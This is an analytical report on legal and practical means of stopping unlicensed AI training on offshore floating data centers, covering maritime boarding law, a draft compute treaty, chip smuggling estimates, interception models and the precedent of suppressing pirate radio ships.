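Suppose chips aboard a Liberian-flagged freighter left Singapore in breach of US law. The United States may punish the exporter if it can reach him, but it may not board the freighter on the high seas without Liberia's permission. A state's power to make rules for people and goods abroad is separate from its power to enforce them there, and the principle that US law follows the goods concerns only the power to make rules. Article 92 of UNCLOS reserves enforcement aboard the freighter to Liberia, and the grounds for boarding in Article 110 do not include smuggling or export license violations. Congress could authorize American officers to board such ships, but that authorization would have force only in US law.

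Washington would find it hard to accept a law that let countries board ships to enforce their export rules. In October 2025 China announced export rules for foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, and suspended them weeks later. Under such a law, a Chinese warship could use rules like those to stop American freight.

The violation still gives the United States a basis for asking Liberia's consent, which Liberia can grant for any reason. It also gives the next port grounds to hold the cargo if that port's own law forbids the transaction. It can support a hot pursuit if the ship broke American law in an American port and the chase began there. But most flag states have no law against carrying accelerators, so they would have nothing to prosecute if they took over the case.

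### A draft treaty with a limit of 16 chips

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers advanced AI an extinction risk, have drafted an agreement that would supply the missing prohibition. The United States and China would lead it. Its main purpose is to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than DeepSeek used for its V3 model.

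The draft also limits hardware so that compliance with the ban can be checked. Under Article V, any set of accelerators with more than 16 H100-equivalents must be kept in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. By the draft's estimate, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the training limit. At the same rate, the 8,000 H100s on a 10 MW platform would take about a day and a half.

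Under the draft treaty, parties must give 14 days' notice before transferring accelerators, at home or abroad, and the treaty's technical body must approve each transfer. The draft sets a presumption of approval for sales between parties and a presumption of denial for sales to non-parties or "entities outside a Party State". That wording seems to cover a platform on the high seas, at least one that flies no party's flag. If a party's flag put the platform within that state's jurisdiction, the owner would still have to declare it and admit inspectors. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to travel from an international airport to any cluster within 12 hours. A boat making 15 knots would need more than 13 hours to cover 200 nautical miles, so inspectors would have to reach a platform that far out by helicopter.

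Article XII lets a party take "protective actions" when there is credible evidence that someone is developing or about to develop superintelligence in breach of the limits. These include sabotage by hacking, military strikes on hardware and the "interdiction or seizure of covered chip clusters". A crate of 4,000 accelerators would count as a covered cluster, since the draft defines a cluster as "any set of AI chips" above the limit. Except in emergencies, parties should first try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. They must publish their reasons and stop once the threat has ended.

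Another clause avoids the problem of proving intent, which makes Article 3bis of the SUA Convention unworkable here. Under this clause, unauthorized development beyond the training limits "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence. No one would have to show what the platform's operator intended, but there would still have to be evidence that the operator was training beyond the limits or about to.

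The draft has no procedure for stopping a ship. Its precedents for Article XII are the sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet computer attack, the June 2025 airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. It cites neither the Proliferation Security Initiative nor the SUA Convention. As a result, it does not specify whom a navy should ask before boarding, how long it must wait for an answer, who would try the suspects or who would compensate an innocent shipowner.

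This gap might be tolerable between parties, which promise not to treat a proper protective action as aggression or retaliate for it. A lawyer could argue that a flag state that accepts this has consented in advance to boardings, but a clause saying so explicitly would be much safer. The promise gives no right to board a non-party's ship, because a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that never joined. For those ships, the draft relies on self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter, including action before an attack. Most governments would probably find that view of self-defense too broad to justify stopping a shipment of chips.

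*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the proposal, accompanies the book from which the proposal grew, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft acknowledges that its writers are "not well-versed in international law". It has the same limit of 16 H100-equivalents and the same 14 days' notice, but a 15-member council votes by majority, whereas the later text would give the United States and China a veto each.

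### The case from non-proliferation

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue more narrowly in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states should treat AI in a similar way to fissile material, chemical weapons and dangerous pathogens. States already cooperate to keep these from terrorists, even when they distrust one another. Under the proposal, governments would track high-end accelerators and stop smuggling, while developers would protect model weights from theft and build safeguards into their systems.

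This gives rivals a reason to agree on something short of a halt. The United States and China could keep racing each other while both wanting to keep large clusters away from terrorist groups. The argument supports a ban on supplying such groups, and perhaps on supplying anyone who hides who the end user is. It applies less easily to a company that openly trains a commercial model on a platform without a license. To ban supplying that company, states would have to agree that any large cluster outside supervision is dangerous, whoever owns it, which is much closer to what Scher and colleagues believe.

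### A model offence

The 2005 protocol could still serve as a template. Nobody seems to have published a draft offence of this kind for AI hardware, so the draft below adapts Article 3bis. A person would commit the offence by unlawfully and intentionally transporting the goods by ship, and "transport" would keep its narrow meaning of arranging or controlling the movement.

| Element | Draft rule | Model |
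|---|---|---|
| Item list | Accelerators, servers containing them, and parts specially designed for those servers | The protocol's clause on nuclear equipment |
| Threshold | More than 16 H100-equivalents sent to one facility within 12 months | The limit in Scher and colleagues' draft |
| Knowledge, for listed items | The person knows that the goods are for a computing facility without the required authorization | The same nuclear clause |
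| Intent, for unlisted items | The goods would contribute significantly to building or running such a facility, and the person intends them to | The protocol's dual-use clause |
| Exemption | A party has licensed the shipment, and it is on its way to the place named in the license | The protocol's exemption for lawful nuclear trade |

The scope of the offense depends mainly on what "required authorization" means. If it meant only a license under the flag state's law, an operator could register a platform in a country that requires none, and supplying it would be legal. The treaty would therefore have to create the requirement itself. Each party would license the large facilities under its jurisdiction, and any other large facility would count as unauthorized. A state outside the treaty could still host a platform, but it would be a crime for the parties' ships and companies to supply it.

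The threshold needs the 12-month rule because an operator could otherwise stay within it by sending two eight-chip servers at a time. It would also need regular revision. Six chips with three times the computing power of an H100 already exceed it, and in a few years a small firm's ordinary server might too. But raising the threshold would let larger shipments through, and by the estimates in Scher and colleagues' draft, 100 H100s would reach the training limit in about four months and 1,000 in about twelve days.

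In the running example, the operator who ordered several thousand accelerators would be guilty, and so would a reseller who knew where they were going. The container line would be guilty only if someone there knew. The exemption would also make a boarding party's work easier. Officers with the flag state's permission could ask for the license number, radio it to an office ashore and compare the named destination with the ship's course. They would not have to show that the chips were dangerous. Forged papers would remain a problem. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 American indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers with genuine-looking serial numbers after shipping the real ones to China.

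### Turbines, transformers and cooling plant

A platform also needs power and cooling, and most of that equipment would not belong on a list of AI hardware. Export officials control such goods through catch-all rules, which cover unlisted goods when the exporter knows of a prohibited end use. American catch-all rules cover nuclear, missile, chemical and biological programs. In May 2025 BIS warned that they may also apply to chips used to train models for weapons programs or military intelligence. They don't apply to a generator for a commercial data center, because that end use isn't prohibited. The model offence would prohibit it when the facility is unauthorized.

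A 10 MW gas turbine would pass the test of significant contribution, since the accelerators are useless without power, but the same machine could run an oil platform. Existing lists include some marine gas turbines, starting at about 24 MW, so they would not cover this one. An operator who orders the turbine for the prohibited use would commit the offence. A manufacturer who suspects that use but wants only the sale probably would not, though he might be liable as an accomplice.

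Power transformers are an even harder case. One for a floating data center can look exactly like one for an offshore wind farm, and both may be going to a site at sea rather than a port. The lack of a destination port, which makes a cargo of accelerators suspicious, is therefore weak evidence against a cargo of transformers.

Some liquid-cooling units are built for particular server racks, so the item list could include them. It could not include seawater pumps or ordinary chillers, because ships, hotels and fish-processing plants buy them too.

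For all three, a catch-all works better at the factory than at sea. An export authority can notify a manufacturer that goods for a named platform need a license, and the manufacturer then cannot plead ignorance. A boarding officer who finds a turbine cannot tell what its seller knew. Scher and colleagues' draft seems to reflect a similar choice, perhaps by accident. It counts power supplies and cooling equipment as "AI hardware", but its notice and interdiction rules cover only chips, and its sales rules cover only chips and chipmaking equipment.

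### Objections to a prohibition

Accelerators are ordinary merchandise for banks, universities and hospitals, whereas weapons treaties mostly ban things that few people trade. But states have restricted ordinary merchandise before. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers chemicals that factories use by the tonne, and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer barred its parties from trading refrigerant gases with non-parties. Both work through permits and quantities. These precedents support similar controls on accelerators as long as licenses arrive quickly. Requiring 14 days' notice and individual approval for every transfer would heavily burden a business that ships constantly, even if approval were presumed.

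The most serious objection seems to be that there is no shared belief that unsupervised computing is wrong. Poison gas, by contrast, had been in disrepute for generations before states agreed to destroy their stocks. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They point out that a norm can come before the harm, since states banned blinding laser weapons without waiting for soldiers to be blinded. However, no industry depended on those weapons, as many now do on computing.

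The dialogue on AI that Washington and Beijing agreed to hold in September 2026 does little to change this. Axios and Reuters reported plans for talks and, according to the American side, a channel for AI incidents, but neither is a rule about shipments. They resemble the early steps in Scher and colleagues' suggested path to a treaty, which starts with declarations and secure communication and only later limits training and hardware. Both governments would have to be willing to treat an unsupervised cluster as a common problem, and they could at least use the dialogue to find out whether they are.

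Governments without large AI industries would object that the rules entrench the leaders. In the later draft, the United States and China would approve each other's exceptions and could veto everyone else's. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has drawn the same complaint for decades. It addressed the complaint by giving states that gave up the bomb a right to peaceful nuclear technology. Scher and colleagues propose a similar bargain, in which parties could buy chips and run approved models and non-parties could not. That may persuade a country that mainly wants AI services, but it would not satisfy one that wants to train its own frontier models. That country would have a motive to host the kind of offshore platform the treaty was meant to stop.

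Finally, adding computer chips to weapons law could weaken that law. Panama might answer boarding requests under the SUA protocol more slowly if some concerned servers. India or Indonesia could point to the change as proof that the great powers will use any boarding regime against whatever trade they dislike. As with the boarding agreements, a separate treaty would largely avoid the problem, but it would start with no parties.

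## What a floating data center needs delivered, and how much of it must be stopped

Even if states agreed on an offence like this one, a navy would need to know how many ships to stop. The computing hardware for the 10 MW platform in the running example could arrive on one small freighter, but fuel deliveries would have to continue for as long as the generators run.

### One shipload of hardware

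*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10 MW with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. That much power can run only 8,000 H100s, but it can easily run 10,000 H100-equivalents of newer chips. The case counts in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that one B200, the H100's successor, equals about 2.5 H100s, so 4,000 B200s would be enough. In 500 eight-chip servers drawing about 14 kW each, they would use about 7 MW, leaving 3 MW for cooling and everything else aboard.

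The weights below are round planning assumptions, not manufacturers' figures. They are based on four servers per rack, 0.8 tonnes per loaded rack and 16 racks per 40-foot container.

| Item | Quantity | Weight | 40-foot containers |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 servers in racks | 500 servers, 125 racks | 100 tonnes | 8 |
| Or H100 servers in racks | 1,000 servers, 250 racks | 200 tonnes | 16 |
| Diesel generators of 2.5 MW | 4, plus 2 spares | 180 tonnes | 6 |
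| Transformers | 5, plus 1 spare | 36 tonnes | 2 |
| Seawater pumps, heat exchangers and pipework | One set | 80 tonnes | 6 |

The order weighs about 400 tonnes and fills 22 containers with B200s, or about 500 tonnes and 30 containers with 8,000 H100s. A real design could differ from these figures by half and still fit on one small container ship. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a working 100-chip facility, including cooling, fits in one 12-metre container. An operator who bought everything in that form would need 100 containers, which one ship could still carry in a single voyage.

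The real platform closest in size is a barge in Stockton, California, which has run a 10 to 12 MW data center on a 1970s hull for several years. Mike Complita, whose firm helped design it, says in MarineLink's *Floating Data Centers* that on a platform without shore power, the generators, fuel and exhaust systems can take up more space than the data center.

### Fifty tonnes of diesel a day

A platform that draws 10 MW burns roughly 50 tonnes of diesel a day, or 60 cubic metres, if its generators turn 40 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity. At that efficiency, the generators need 25 MW of fuel energy, or 2,160 gigajoules a day, and a kilogram of diesel holds about 43 megajoules.

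The platform would burn about 1,500 tonnes of fuel a month and more than 18,000 a year. Within about eight days, the fuel burned would outweigh its B200 servers and machinery combined. One small tanker a month could deliver this fuel.

### The first 28 hours

Epoch AI defines the H100-equivalent by dense 8-bit operations, and an H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ of these a second. At 50 percent utilization, ten thousand H100-equivalents would perform about 10¹⁹ operations a second and pass 10²⁴ operations, the training limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, in about 28 hours.

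Other proposals set the limit at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷, and the case for stopping ships depends heavily on which limit is used. The last two columns below show how many H100-equivalents would reach each limit within a year, and what share of the 10,000 a navy would have to stop to prevent that.

| Limit, in operations | Time for all 10,000 | Diesel burned | Enough to get there in a year | Share to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
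| 10²⁴ | 28 hours | 58 tonnes | 32 | 99.7% |
| 10²⁵ | 12 days | 580 tonnes | 320 | 97% |
| 10²⁷ | 3.2 years | 58,000 tonnes | 32,000 | None |

Under the strictest limit, a navy that stopped nine-tenths of the chips would delay the operator by about ten days. Stopping later fuel deliveries would not affect that first training run, because any platform would start with more than 58 tonnes of fuel in its tanks. Under the loosest limit, the platform would need more than three years to break the rule, even with every chip delivered, and would need about 39 monthly fuel deliveries in that time.

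These times are best cases for the operator. Engineers would need weeks to get a new cluster working, probably longer on a moving hull, and training times double if the model needs 16-bit arithmetic. No operator would willingly spend a year training on 32 chips. The weeks of setup help a navy only if it uses them to stop something other than the chips, which are already aboard by then.

Later deliveries still matter after training because the operator needs power to run the finished model for customers or to train the next one. Stopping them helps less if a government mainly fears the model itself, since the operator could send the weights ashore by satellite.

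### Telling accelerators from other servers

Plutonium and uranium emit radiation, so a boarding party with a portable detector has some chance of noticing them through a container wall, though highly enriched uranium emits only weakly. Interdictions have relied on detectors less than this suggests. The centrifuge parts on the BBC China, for example, were not radioactive, and officials found them because they already knew which ship to search.

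A server full of accelerators looks much like any other server, and no detector can show who ordered it. A decision to board therefore has to rest on intelligence, paperwork, or checks of the chips themselves.

Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as the least effective way to confirm a chip's location. American exporters must file shipment details electronically before goods leave, and they receive a transaction number. BIS and US customs can see these filings, so an American officer aboard a freighter could have the number checked ashore, much like the license number in the model offence.

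A case from October 2026 shows the weakness of this check. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse the owner of a California computer company of sending restricted servers to China while naming customers in Malaysia and Singapore. One purchase order covered 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million, and the packing list showed a shipment from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. The indictment alleges that a co-conspirator wrote in an email soon afterwards that all 27 had gone on to China. An officer checking the cargo on its way to Malaysia would have found papers that matched the voyage.

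Serial numbers are harder to explain away, but officers need a list to compare them with. BIS records show what exporters have shipped to a customer over time, but not what the customer has on site today. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a central registry. Because labels can be forged, they treat them only as a first screen and prefer to switch the chip on and verify its identity using a cryptographic key stored inside it. Officers can't do that with chips in a sealed container in mid-ocean, though technicians in port could test a sample.

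Trade statistics can reveal diversion on land long after it happens. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The same comparison would miss shipments to a platform on the high seas, since no customs office there records what arrives.

### What the smuggling estimates show

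The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, 2025) bases this estimate on simulations that extrapolate from press reports of individual cases, and describes it as a distribution of possible outcomes rather than a count. The evidence included 132 listings for restricted chips on Chinese online marketplaces.

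Epoch AI later estimated that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been diverted to China through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's computing power. It used two methods. The first added up alleged diversions and adjusted the sum for false allegations and undiscovered cases. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China by how much each seems to sell. Their medians, about 530,000 and 700,000, are fairly close.

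For 2024 alone, Epoch AI estimates that 169,000 chips were smuggled, while CNAS's model gives 136,000. Epoch AI took part of its method from CNAS, so the agreement between them is weaker support for either estimate than it seems.

The listed allegations total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for nearly nine-tenths of that. Neither case has reached a verdict. Fortune (2026) reports that the Super Micro co-founder whom prosecutors call the ringleader has pleaded not guilty and that his trial has moved to March 2027. Megaspeed says it complies with export law, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Epoch AI discounts both cases in its model, which is one reason its range is so wide.

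The estimated totals are uncertain, but a determined buyer could almost certainly find enough chips for the platform. Ten thousand H100-equivalents is 1.5 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate and about 3 percent of its low estimate. CNAS cites a report that one smuggler handled an order for 2,400 H100s. Four such orders would contain more chips than 10 MW could run.

### Location checks at sea

Checking a chip's location by timing its reply to a trusted server would be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and a network of servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. For comparison, $12.5 million is about the price of 45 H100 servers. Developers have built a rough version for the H100, and Nvidia is working on its own for newer chips. Infobae reports that in September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at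 Georgetown University, found this method the cheapest of the options that the Chip Security Act would allow.

The act may not require this, since it also allows inspections. Under the version that a House committee passed unanimously in March 2026, the Commerce Department would choose the method and have up to a year after enactment to impose a requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, claims no legal expertise but objects that the "periodic" inspections in that version need not be random or unannounced, which gives a dishonest owner time to prepare. That seems right, and inspections of a licensed platform would have the same weakness, since inspectors could hardly reach one far offshore unnoticed.

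Timing checks would also be imprecise on the open ocean. Suppose a platform replied through a low-orbit satellite link in 30 milliseconds. Light covers 9,000 km in that time, so the reply would prove only that the chip was within 4,500 km of the server. This could confirm that the chips were in the right ocean, but not that they were on the licensed platform.

Checks would be more useful for flagging chips that never reach their declared data center. A rule could require every exported chip to report from its declared address within, say, 14 days. A freighter at 15 knots covers about 5,000 nautical miles in that time, so on most routes the alarm would come after the delivery. A shorter deadline would catch more ships at sea, but it would also cause false alarms when a port was congested or a building was not ready.

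Avellar and Grunewald also describe random return requests. An official picks a serial number, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate. An owner whose chips were on a platform far out at sea would struggle to comply. The burden on honest owners would be small, since data centers already replace faulty chips, at about 0.45 percent a year in one study. But officials can only send requests to registered owners, so this check too works at the declared address and doesn't help a navy decide which ship to follow.

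### A simple interception model

If a navy stops each equal-sized consignment of chips with probability p, a fraction 1 − p arrives on average, so an operator must ship D/(1 − p) chips to expect D to arrive. If the navy stops each fuel delivery independently with the same probability, the chance that m deliveries in a row all arrive is (1 − p)ᵐ.

Epoch AI provides a rough starting point for p. It assumes that investigators and journalists eventually uncover between 10 and 80 percent of diverted computing power, with a median of 25 percent, a figure partly based on tax evasion and corporate fraud. These discoveries often come long after the chips have arrived, and Epoch AI itself remarks that "detection is easier than interception", so 25 percent is probably too high for p when chips move through ordinary trade.

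On the final leg to the platform, by contrast, a warship waiting nearby would see almost every ship approach, so p would depend mostly on how many of the flag states agreed to a boarding. It could be close to 1 if all the supply ships were Panamanian and Panama agreed, or close to 0 if they flew the flag of a state that always refused.

The table assumes 10,000 chips and monthly fuel deliveries for a year. The last two columns also assume that the platform holds one or two months of spare fuel and that the next tanker to get through refills the platform's tanks, so it loses power only after missing two or three deliveries in a row.

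| Chance of stopping each delivery | Chips sent to land 10,000 | All 12 fuel deliveries arrive | Power all year, one month spare | Power all year, two months spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11,111 | 28% | 90% | 99% |
| 25% | 13,333 | 3% | 55% | 88% |
| 50% | 20,000 | 0.02% | 9% | 42% |
| 90% | 100,000 | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | 0.1% |

Intercepting chip shipments works like a tax on the buyer. The 27 servers in the Californian case cost about $35,000 per chip, so 10,000 chips would cost about $350 million. Stopping a quarter of the chips raises the average cost of getting 10,000 delivered to about $467 million, and stopping half raises it to about $700 million. That might ruin a start-up, but a state or a rich company could pay.

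An average also doesn't show how little hardware has to get through. If 37 consignments like the one of 27 servers set out for the platform, each would carry 216 chips, and together they would carry about as many H100s as 10 MW can run. A navy with a 90 percent chance of stopping each consignment would still have a 98 percent chance of missing at least one, and the chips in a single consignment would pass 10²⁴ operations in about 54 days. To have an even chance of stopping all 37, the navy would need about a 98.1 percent chance of stopping each one. As far as the public totals show, no interdiction regime on record has come near that rate.

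Fuel is a far more promising target if the platform has no reserves, because a navy that stopped only one tanker in ten would probably interrupt it at some point during the year. With one month of spare fuel, the platform would have a 90 percent chance of running all year at the same 10 percent interception rate. That reserve would take up about 1,800 cubic metres of tank, which is not much on an offshore platform. If the operator moored an old tanker with 30,000 tonnes of diesel alongside before anybody objected, the platform could run for 600 days without another delivery.

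The formulas treat deliveries as independent, but real ones would not be. After one seizure, investigators can trace the buyer's other orders, so p should rise. Insurers may also refuse further voyages. But a flag state that has refused one boarding will probably refuse the next, and the operator will put the remaining cargo on that state's ships, which would lower p. Over time, p is likely to become either very high or very low.

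Fuel is therefore a reasonable target for a government that wants to wear down a long-running commercial platform, but a poor one for preventing a single training run. To prevent a training run, the government has to stop nearly all of the accelerators before they reach the platform.

### When there are few deliveries to stop

The model fails if the platform leaves a shipyard complete. PortNews, citing Bloomberg, quotes a Samsung executive as saying the company could supply a floating data center from a Korean yard in as little as 12 months. Seatrium's 30 MW design puts six 5 MW modules on a barge with its own power generation, according to the trade magazine Offshore, and two such modules would make up the example platform. If the yard also installed the servers, a navy would have one target, a barge towed at perhaps 6 knots, which is easy to find and follow. But the outcome would depend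 on one request to one flag state, and at p = 25 percent the entire cluster would arrive three times out of four.

Servers, unlike a month's diesel, are also light enough to fly. The 500 B200 servers weigh about 70 tonnes without their racks. The right of visit applies to ships, and the Chicago Convention on civil aviation bars states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, so a government would have to stop the cargo at the departure airport or refuse the aircraft passage through its own airspace. Distance limits air delivery, because a platform more than 200 nautical miles out is near the limit of a loaded helicopter's round-trip range without refuelling.

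Wave power would remove the fuel deliveries, so m would be zero and (1 − p)ᵐ would be 1. *Offshore* gives the planned output of Mocean's floats as 500 kilowatts to 1 MW each, so 10 to 20 of them would match the example. Each would carry its own servers and batteries. Mocean designed them mainly for running finished models, and they are still a future prospect. An operator would need workboats instead of fuel tankers, because a field of separate floats would require far more installation and maintenance voyages than one platform.

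A marine reactor would run for years between refuellings. It would also be the easiest item on the list to control before it left land, because reactors and their fuel already need export licences and attract nuclear regulators' attention. A private operator could hardly buy one without a government's help, and a government that supplied a reactor would probably also refuse boardings.

### Shipyards and ports

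Shipyards and ports, where the host state can inspect under its own law, suit different cargoes.

A platform spends months in a shipyard, and few companies can build a large one. PortNews names Hanwha Ocean, Hyundai Heavy Industries and Keppel alongside Samsung, so most of the likely builders are in South Korea and Singapore. MarineLink reports that the US Coast Guard does not treat floating data centers as inspected vessels if they are moored to shore and carry no passengers. It adds that most owners voluntarily seek a classification society's approval because insurers and lenders care about it. A government could ask builders and classification societies to report any design meant for use far offshore, and require a named operator, a flag and a licence before the hull leaves the yard.

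Engineers would also first switch the servers on at the yard. During commissioning, chips can prove their identity and location, which they cannot do in a sealed container. An inspector who arrived that week could compare every serial number with export records and hold the barge if they did not match. This inspection would be more effective against a platform fitted out this way than any number of later boardings, provided that the country where the yard is located had a rule to enforce.

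Yard controls miss platforms that never pass through a large yard, such as old barges and ships that have been converted. Many smaller yards can do this work, and an operator can take delivery of an empty hull and install the servers later.

All cargo that travels by sea passes through a port, but 22 containers are easy to miss among the thousands on a large ship, and officials can open only a few. Choosing which to open from advance notices and export filings would work better than looking for suspicious boxes. CNAS recommended in 2025 that BIS require notification of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. But staff are scarce, and BIS then had a budget of $191 million for all its work. CNAS calculated that the likely profits from three reported smuggling cases were more than double what the bureau spent enforcing export controls.

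Tracking could start even earlier, at the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, so inspectors could follow each new accelerator from there to its data center. They concede that small quantities are easier to divert in transport, and they analyse only technical feasibility, not law or politics. Their scheme would also do little about the smuggled chips already in circulation, which number in the hundreds of thousands if the estimates are roughly right.

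A government with enough inspectors for only one of these places should probably put them where the chips are loaded. An operator can get a hull, a generator and diesel almost anywhere, but advanced accelerators come from a handful of suppliers, and each chip has a serial number.

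## Cutting off crews and suppliers, as was done to offshore radio

A government that cannot board a supply ship may still be able to prosecute the people who load it, work on the platform or pay for what the platform produces. In the 1960s several European governments used this approach against radio stations on ships anchored just outside their waters.

### The radio ships

Most European broadcasting at the time was a state monopoly with no advertising and little pop music, so entrepreneurs went to sea to offer both. Robertson (1982), in *The Suppression of Pirate Radio Broadcasting*, counts as many as eleven stations in the mid-1960s, on converted ferries and lightships and on disused wartime forts. A survey commissioned by Radio Caroline estimated that Caroline and its rival Radio London had more than 8 million listeners. The BBC's estimate of the pirates' combined audience was much lower,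 about a quarter of the audience for its own light-music service.

The press called offshore broadcasters pirates, though they committed no piracy in the legal sense. They did break a 1959 ban on broadcasting from ships outside national territory, imposed by the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies. But the agency had no power to enforce the ban, and a coastal state could not board a ship registered elsewhere.

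Platforms fixed to the seabed were easier to close. In 1964 Britain redrew the baselines from which it measured its territorial sea, which brought several forts inside it. The REM island, a purpose-built platform, stood just outside Dutch waters. The Netherlands argued that the law should not leave such a structure outside every state's authority, and that the nearest coastal state should have that authority. Dutch officials then landed on the platform and shut down the transmitter, and no other state protested. This argument would not work for a data center in mid-ocean, because no coastal state would be near enough to make it.

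### What the laws punished

Governments dealt with the radio ships by targeting those who helped them. The Council of Europe's *European Agreement for the Prevention of Broadcasts* (1965) required each party to punish operating an offshore station or knowingly collaborating with one. Britain's *Marine, &c. Broadcasting (Offences) Act 1967* set out these offences in more detail.

| Type of help | European Agreement | British Act |
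|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Providing, maintaining or repairing it | Providing the ship; supplying, installing or repairing its transmitter |
| Supplies | Providing them | Supplying goods for the ship, the transmitter or the "sustentation or comfort" of those aboard |
| Transport | Carrying people, equipment or supplies | Carrying goods or people to or from the ship |
| Staff | Operating the station | Operating the transmitter, presenting, performing or hiring crew |
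| Programs and advertising | Ordering or producing material, including advertisements; advertising services | Supplying records and scripts, advertising, publishing program times |

The agreement created no new power to board ships. Each party applied its law to its own nationals, including those at sea, and to foreigners on its territory or its ships. Robertson points out that any party could have done this alone, and he thinks the agreement mattered mainly because it strengthened governments' resolve.

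A British supplier was guilty if he had "reasonable cause to believe" that the ship was broadcasting, which is far easier to prove than the weapons purpose that the SUA Convention requires for dual-use goods. A company named as a sponsor in a broadcast counted as an advertiser unless it could prove otherwise. Offenders faced up to two years in prison, and directors could be liable for offences caused by their neglect.

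The Act was less strict about ordinary crew. Hiring a cook for the radio ship was an offence, but working as one apparently was not, as long as the cook did not broadcast or operate the transmitter.

Both texts also allowed for emergencies. The agreement exempted any help given to a vessel in distress or to protect human life. The British Act gave boatmen a defence if they were carrying goods or people to save lives or to get medical care to someone aboard.

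### What closed and what survived

The stations off Britain went silent one after another on 14 August 1967, before the Act took effect at midnight, according to the Adam Smith Institute's *Shutting down pop stations*. Only Radio Caroline continued. The Act was probably not the only cause of the long-term result. Listeners also had less reason to want the ships back, because the BBC soon started Radio 1, a pop station, and hired most of Radio London's presenters, as Hackaday's *Radio Piracy on the High Seas* (2019) recounts.

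Radio Caroline moved its offices and supply boats to Amsterdam. This was lawful because the Netherlands did not outlaw such trade until 1974, the year it joined the agreement, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *European Agreement for the prevention of broadcasts*. The station went silent in early 1968 because creditors had its two ships towed to the Netherlands over unpaid bills. The British ban may have contributed by cutting its advertising income.

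offshoreradio.info's *The Wet And Wild History Of Radio Caroline A* (2023) traces the rest. Caroline returned in September 1972 on the Mi Amigo and stayed on the air, on and off, until that ship sank in March 1980. In 1982 Robertson could write about the pirates as a finished episode. The next year Caroline came back on a larger ship, the Ross Revenge.

Advertising was hard to police. Robertson reports that Caroline mixed dummy commercials with real ones so that investigators could not tell which companies had paid. In 1977, companies whose advertisements listeners had heard denied buying airtime, as did their foreign parent companies.

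In 1985 the British government chartered a vessel, the Dioptric Surveyor, to watch the supply boats and record who came and went, according to the fan site Radio London. Laser 558, a newer station with American presenters, left the air that November, but Caroline was still broadcasting when the watch ended.

Ignoring short breaks, Caroline broadcast for about 15 of the 23 years between the Act and the station's last offshore program in 1990. This was a success as radio policy, since one ship playing records did little harm. The same result would be poor for unlicensed computing, because a single surviving platform could be enough to train a dangerous model.

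### The raid on the Ross Revenge

On 19 August 1989 Dutch and British officials boarded Radio Caroline's ship, the Ross Revenge, in the North Sea and stripped it of its equipment. They acted after complaints that the station's programs were jamming an emergency frequency, according to *British Pirate Radio Resumes Operations From North Sea Ship*, a Reuters report in the Los Angeles Times (1989). The station's own account, *The Hard Fought Road To Recovery*, maintains that the boarders had no powers in international waters.

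The legality of the raid depended largely on whether the ship still had a valid flag. offshoreradio.info's *The booty comes back* reports that the Dutch authorities had agreed by 1992 to return the equipment, on condition that Caroline took no further legal action against their government. This condition suggests the authorities saw some risk in a court case.

The British crew had refused to leave the ship, and one of them had hidden vital parts. Caroline was broadcasting again within seven weeks. On the morning of the raid, police in the Netherlands and France had also arrested staff of Radio Monique, a Dutch-language station that shared the ship. Radio Monique never recovered. Judging by this one case, the arrests on land did more lasting damage than the boarding.

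British law still covers offshore radio stations and their suppliers. Anyone who carries goods or people to one faces an unlimited fine, two years in prison and the loss of the boat, according to the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 366 Amendment 1* (2020).

### Article 109

Offshore broadcasting also has its own article in UNCLOS. Under Article 109, the following states may prosecute someone for unauthorized broadcasting from the high seas:

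- the flag state of the ship;
- the state where the installation is registered, if the station is on one;
- the person's state of nationality;
- any state where people can receive the broadcasts;
- any state whose authorized radio communications suffer interference.

Any of these states may also arrest the people and the ship on the high seas and seize the equipment, without asking the flag state. Guilfoyle, a scholar of maritime law, calls this the most unusual criminal jurisdiction in UNCLOS. The convention took effect only in 1994, after the radio ships had almost disappeared, so governments have had little occasion to use this power.

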